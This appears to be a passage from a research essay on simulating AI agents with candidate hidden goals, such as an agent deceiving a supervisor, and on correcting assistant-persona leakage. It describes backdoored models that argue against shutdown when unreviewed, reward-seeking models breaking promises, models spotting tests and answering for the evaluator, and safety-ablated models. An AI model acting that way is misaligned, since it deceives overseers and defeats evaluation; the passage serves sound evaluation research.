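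Base models are also harder to control. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with a partly completed form that had a space for the decision, and the models put about 90% of their probability on valid decisions. With a looser ending, this fell below 10%. A form works for a single choice, such as whether agent B corrects the report, but it is much less suitable for a deception that lasts several weeks, in which the agent has to write emails, use software and react to others. A base model might write the supervisor's reply as well, or finish the story early. Because base models often fail to produce a coherent dialogue, Yoon and colleagues rejected them for their comparison.

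Much of what people have written about scheming machines is fiction, in which the machine makes ominous speeches and is eventually found out. A base model that reads a description of a secretly ambitious AI may simulate that kind of character, even though a real purchasing agent that wanted good marks would more likely send routine emails about packaging.

An assistant model can follow a familiar story instead of giving the answer it would otherwise give. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran Solomon Asch's classic psychology experiment on conformity, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before answering themselves. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, the open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the others. When the prompt said that it was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model went along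 83% of the time. In some replies, it gave the right answer and then changed it to match the group's.

The model may have recognised the experiment and reproduced its famous result, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose can't rule out either explanation. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the conformity rate under the named prompt fell to 39%, which suggests that familiarity contributed. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either prompt, so the effect depends on the model. A prompt that calls agent B "deceptive" or "misaligned" carries the same risk, because it can evoke a story familiar from the model's training data. Describing B's situation without those words would reduce the risk, although a plain office scene may bring back the helpful professional persona.

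One could also train the simulator on records of how the simulated agents behave, without removing its safety training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* reports that modest training on human behaviour made an instruction-trained model more human-like. However, there are no records of how agents with the candidate goals behave.

### Access and misuse

Few observers can choose freely among these models. Yoon and colleagues warn that developers withhold helpful-only models from the public, and that these models may still have some safety training. Developers typically build them to find weaknesses in other models by attacking them, so they have little reason to make them clean baselines. Researchers inside a company can use its helpful-only model, but outsiders often can't check their results.

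More people can use ablation, but it requires access to the weights, so an observer has to use an open model even if a closed one would be better at planning and negotiation. Ablation may remove some of the leakage, but the simulator's lack of skill could cause errors instead. An outsider with enough computing power could train a matched pair like the one Yoon and colleagues made, but the quality may suffer, since their models produced garbled Korean.

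Models that comply with everything are also dangerous outside the simulation. In the court experiment, ablation nearly quadrupled compliance with harmful requests, and a publicly available ablated version of the same Llama model complied with 82.5% of them. Wuhrmann and colleagues intend their version to run only on the court's own machines, behind access controls, and they released neither its weights nor the prompts used to make it. A research group would need similar precautions, and it should give a simulated agent mock tools instead of a real email account or bank connection.

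For many goal-discriminating tests, this would be a lot of risk for little benefit. Agent B has to mislead a supervisor about some savings, and a model can play it without being willing to explain how to make a weapon. Even when a candidate goal is seriously harmful, the observer usually only needs to know whether the agent would act, so the scene can leave out the technical details.

An ordinary model given a simple role may also refuse less than one would expect. When Wuhrmann and colleagues told the unmodified Llama model in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court, its refusals halved on a sample that included many difficult prompts. In another of Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide points between two groups. A one-sentence description of its personality sharply reduced these refusals, whether it described an agreeable or a disagreeable person. But such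 a sentence can also change the behaviour under study. In the Asch experiment with the named prompt, the agreeable description raised the model's conformity from 83% to 97%.

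## Checking and correcting a simulation

Most observers will have to use an ordinary assistant model as their simulator. They can measure how far its behaviour differs from that of real agents, correct for some of the error, or ask it for a judgement instead of having it play the agent. Researchers have tested some of these methods on puzzles, personas and simulated users. Others are only proposals, and nobody appears to have tried any of them on simulated agents with candidate goals.

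### Agents with known goals

Researchers can make agents with known goals by training a goal into a model, since no archive of such agents exists. An observer could then describe the goal to the simulator, put the simulated and trained agents in the same situations, and compare how often each takes a given action. This check is a proposal, but some of the agents it needs are already available.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, built to compare tools for auditing models. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. All of them play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from synthetic documents about how PRISM-4 had behaved in invented evaluations.

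Checking a simulator against the models trained on conversations would be partly circular, because those models imitate a simulation. The researchers produced the conversations by prompting a helpful-only Claude model to act as PRISM-4. If Claude toned the behaviour down, the trained models probably do too, and a simulator with the same fault will look accurate. The models trained on documents avoid this problem, but Llama still had to infer how PRISM-4 would behave in conversation, and Llama is itself an assistant simulating another character. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are also habits rather than goals.

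These models also show that disclosure isn't always leakage. They often confessed their hidden behaviour when asked, before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. If the simulated warehouse agent B tells a colleague that it wants good marks, the simulation may be accurate if B's developers never taught it to hide anything.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five matched pairs of models. One model in each pair has a fault, such as leaving out risks or arguing against its own shutdown, that appears only when its instructions say nobody will review its replies. The other model lacks the fault. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing out the fault without those instructions, and the two models showed it at indistinguishable rates. A good simulator should therefore predict a clear difference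 within a pair when the instructions say nobody will review the replies, and no difference otherwise. A simulator that predicts a difference in both cases is exaggerating whatever its prompt mentions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies the goals closest to those in the warehouse. It tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. Because these aims, like low costs and good marks, usually lead to the same behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of each model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. For a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the copy trained on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke a promise to a supervisor in 87% of runs.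 The copy trained on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty did so in 9%.

An observer could put a simulator in the same situation, tell it to play an agent that wants high scores, and see whether it produces a gap of similar size. However, nobody knew o3's goal in advance, because the experiment was designed to measure it. Højmark and colleagues validated their method on other models whose targets were known, so those models would make better reference agents. The researchers also found that some models recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and gave whatever answer they thought the evaluator wanted, so a mismatch between a simulation and a real agent may come from the test rather than the simulator.

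### Inverting the mixture

With a reference agent, an observer can estimate the leakage weight in the mixture model. If the real agent commits an act with probability $p$, its simulation with probability $q$, and the simulator with no assigned goal with probability $r$, then

$$\lambda=\frac{p-q}{p-r}, \qquad p=\frac{q-\lambda r}{1-\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference agent commits some act in 70% of runs, its simulation in 34%, and the simulator without a goal in 10%. The leakage weight is then 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. The reference agent has to behave differently from the assistant, because the first formula divides by zero if $p$ and $r$ are equal.

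The observer can now correct the simulation of an untested agent. In the theory section's example, the simulated agent with goal A committed a harmful act with probability 0.39, and the assistant's default was 0.05. The corrected probability is (0.39 − 0.6 × 0.05) / 0.4 = 0.9, the true value. The same correction raises goal B's probability from 0.07 to its true value of 0.10.

The correction divides by 0.4, which multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. If the 0.39 comes from 100 runs, the standard error grows from about 0.05 to about 0.12, and getting back to the original precision would take 625 runs. Any error in the measured default adds to the error in the corrected estimate.

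A mistaken leakage weight does more harm, and extra runs don't fix it. The table shows the results when the observer assumes a value other than the true weight of 0.6.

| Assumed λ | Act under goal A | Act under goal B | Gap | Probability of A if the agent refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
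| 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Correcting too little still helps here. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate for goal A is 0.73, much closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.39. Correcting slightly too much is more dangerous, because it makes the observer nearly certain that an agent that refrains doesn't have goal A. With a weight above about 0.64, the corrected probability exceeds 1, which at least shows that something is wrong. An observer who is unsure of the weight should therefore use a lower estimate of it.

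All this assumes that the same weight applies to both the reference agent and the new one. A weight measured on small fibs may be far too low for forgery. The observer can check by estimating λ in several situations and using it to predict the reference agent's behaviour in a situation left out of the estimate. The observer has to compare predictions with behaviour case by case because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a simulator's errors can cancel out in the aggregate. For example, a simulator that is 20 points too honest about invoices and 20 points too dishonest about reports gets the average right despite being wrong in both cases.

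### Asking the model to judge instead of act

A model can also estimate, without playing agent B, how likely B is to correct the overstated report. If it predicts that B would lie, it can say so without writing the lie itself, so the assistant's honesty no longer conflicts with an accurate prediction.

*AutoToM* infers mental states from estimates of this kind. It lists beliefs and goals the agent might have, uses a language model to estimate how likely the observed action is under each combination, and combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or includes earlier parts of the story. In one example, a man who has been looking for salmon is about to open the microwave. He would be unlikely to do that if he thought the salmon was somewhere else, so the system puts the probability that he expects to find it there at 99.8%.

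Across five benchmarks, *AutoToM* answered 80.9% of questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 63.4% when asked directly. GPT-4o also supplied the estimates inside *AutoToM*, so the improvement came from breaking the problem into steps. On questions about goals, *AutoToM* scored 62% to GPT-4o's 32% in one benchmark and 77% to 57% in another. Its estimates could be inaccurate when several possibilities were similar, which is a concern for tests meant to distinguish between goals, because the candidate goals are usually hard to tell apart.

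*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* has models infer an agent's goal from its actions in a planning puzzle. Each model sees some of the actions and divides a total score of 1 among the candidate goals. An answer counts as correct if the true goal gets the highest score or ties for it.

| | After 10% of actions | After all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
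| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Conventional program | 45% | 99% |

The conventional program counts how many of the steps each goal requires the agent has already taken. GPT-OSS-20B's early lead over this program is partly an artefact of the scoring, because after a tenth of the actions the model typically named about five goals, while the program named one or two. GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list, so an observer should shuffle the candidates between runs. Judging goals this way is useful once the real agent has acted, but to choose a test beforehand, the observer needs the probability of each act under each goal, as in *AutoToM*.

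Judging may avoid only the assistant's refusals, and not its other dispositions. These benchmarks don't test this, because the assistant has little reason to care who has the salmon or which block goes on top. The coin-toss experiment suggests that some bias would remain, since the assistant's preferences affected the model's output even on a matter of pure chance. The comparison is loose, because the model in that experiment was continuing a user's message rather than answering a question about probability. Still, a model could acknowledge that agents sometimes lie but underestimate how often the agent it is judging would.

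Part of Mannekote and colleagues' trust-game framework compares a model's judgements with its actions. The model forecasts what it will do as a particular person over several rounds, then plays that person against a partner with a fixed strategy. Agreement between forecast and play wouldn't show that either is accurate, but adding a trained agent with a known goal would make it possible to check accuracy. If the judgements were biased towards good behaviour only when the act was harmful, the assistant's dispositions would be the likely cause.

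A judge can rate only the acts that somebody thinks to ask about. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business, it came up with price-fixing by itself, which an observer's prepared list might have omitted. It may work better to let simulated agents act first and then have a model estimate the probability of each different thing they did, though this combination is also untested.

### Training a model to play roles

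Rewording the prompt did little to improve the portrayal of villains, so some researchers train the model to play roles better. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, start from a side effect of training on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards only correct answers, so the model comes to favour whatever style of response tends to produce them. In their simplified account, the probability of style $s$ after training is

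$$\pi^*(s)\propto \pi_0(s)\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_0(s)$ is its probability before training, $\mu(s)$ is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer, and a smaller β lets training change the model more. Styles that rarely lead to correct answers get crowded out. When a judge compared two models playing a kindergartener who solves maths problems, it preferred Llama 3.1 8B in 50% of cases and the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had this kind of training, in 33%. The rest were ties.

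As a remedy, Oh and colleagues add a randomly chosen persona to the prompt of each training problem and leave the reward unchanged. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same maths problems with and without personas. The original model scored 3.19 for staying consistent with a persona on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark. Training without personas lowered this to 3.06, and training with them raised it to 3.41.

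But the method also rewards every persona for getting the right answer. On a harder maths test, the ratio of the worst persona's accuracy to the best persona's rose from 0.62 to 0.82. Oh and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is for someone who wants maths help. In a simulation, it would be homogenization, because a real kindergartener should do far worse than a mathematician. The trained personas stay in character better, but their results become more alike. Similarly, Agents A and B could become easier to tell apart in conversation while doing more similar things with the report.

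Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, reward consistency directly. One of their problems was that simulated patients with depression seemed cured after a few exchanges with a therapist, which they link to training that makes assistants cheerful. They had a second language model judge whether each line fitted the persona in the prompt. The share of lines that fitted is

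$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t),$$

where $P$ is the prompt, $r_t$ is line $t$ of the simulated person's $T$ lines, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the two consistent and 0 if not. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by trial and error, with these judgements as the reward. Consistency rose by 58.5% for casual conversation partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in longer conversations.

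The same score was both the reward and the main measure of success, so a large gain is unsurprising, although a small human evaluation also found improvement. The score measures agreement with the prompt, not with real patients, some of whom get better. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise justified changes of mind. It could also penalise concealment. If agent B tells its supervisor that it cares only about saving money, a judge that compares this line with "wants good marks" may mark it as an inconsistency, even though the lie serves that goal.

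A reward based on actual behaviour would avoid this. *OdysSim* (2026) trains specialist models with rewards from 23 benchmarks for simulating human behaviour, then trains a single model on 58,702 of the examples the specialists produce. Agents trained to have particular goals could supply similar rewards for simulated agents. The observer would need to keep some of those agents out of the training to use as a check.

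### Simple controls

The easiest control is to run every situation with no goal in the prompt. This measures the assistant's default, $r$, and shows whether the goal has any effect. When Zhang and colleagues did this with fictional characters, the model with no persona in the prompt usually still chose an action the character would have accepted.

Describing a goal can also change behaviour just by bringing up a subject. Højmark and colleagues found that an early version of o3 broke its promise in 40% of runs after one set of documents and 24% after the other, but both figures were well below the rate before it had read any. They suspect that all the documents made honesty more salient. Comparing only the two sets would not have revealed the shared drop. The warehouse observer could add a control prompt that describes the supervisor and the marks but doesn't say that the agent wants good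 ones.

Observers should record a refusal as a missing prediction, not as an action, because the real agent wouldn't tell its supervisor that it can't help with the role-play. In the theory section's example, 80 of 100 runs end in refusals and 10 of the other 20 produce falsified reports. The observer should report a falsification rate between 10%, if the agent would have falsified none of the 80 missing reports, and 90%, if it would have falsified them all.

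Counting missing answers as mistakes can also mislead. In the goal-recognition experiment, Qwen 3.5 9B scored only 24.5% even when it saw every action, mainly because it often left the answer blank. It named so few goals that it could have answered at most about a third of the problems, and it got at least 70% of those right.

A third control is a goal that the assistant would clearly oppose, such as making the company lose money without anyone noticing. If the simulated agent still looks for bargains, leakage is a likely cause, but the model may also be bad at following unusual goals. To separate these explanations, the observer can add an odd but harmless goal, such as buying from suppliers in alphabetical order. If the simulator buys in alphabetical order but won't waste money, leakage is probably the cause, while if it follows neither goal, it probably lacks skill. Kane and colleagues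 used harmless oddities in a similar way to show that Gemma has a particular tendency to express distress, comparing how readily it learned to do so with how readily it learned to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. If the simulator pursues the hostile goal with enthusiasm, little of the assistant's caution is leaking in that situation, though the simulator may just be obeying orders.

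Finally, the observer can repeat the simulation with models from different developers. This exposes quirks of a single model, such as a tendency toward violence unrelated to the goal. If the models give different predictions of how agents A and B will behave, at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, because developers train their assistants towards similar ideals. If every model had a leakage weight of 0.6 and the same default, they would all put the harmful act at 0.39 under goal A and be wrong by the same amount. Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models agree much more often than two people do, even when naming a city or a flower.

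A standard formula shows how little the extra models may add. If the errors of $n$ models are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the models reduces the error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.8, five models are worth about 1.2. Agreement would count for more between models with different post-training, such as an assistant and a base model, because the assistant persona couldn't easily explain it. Even these may have learned from much the same text, including the same stories about scheming machines.
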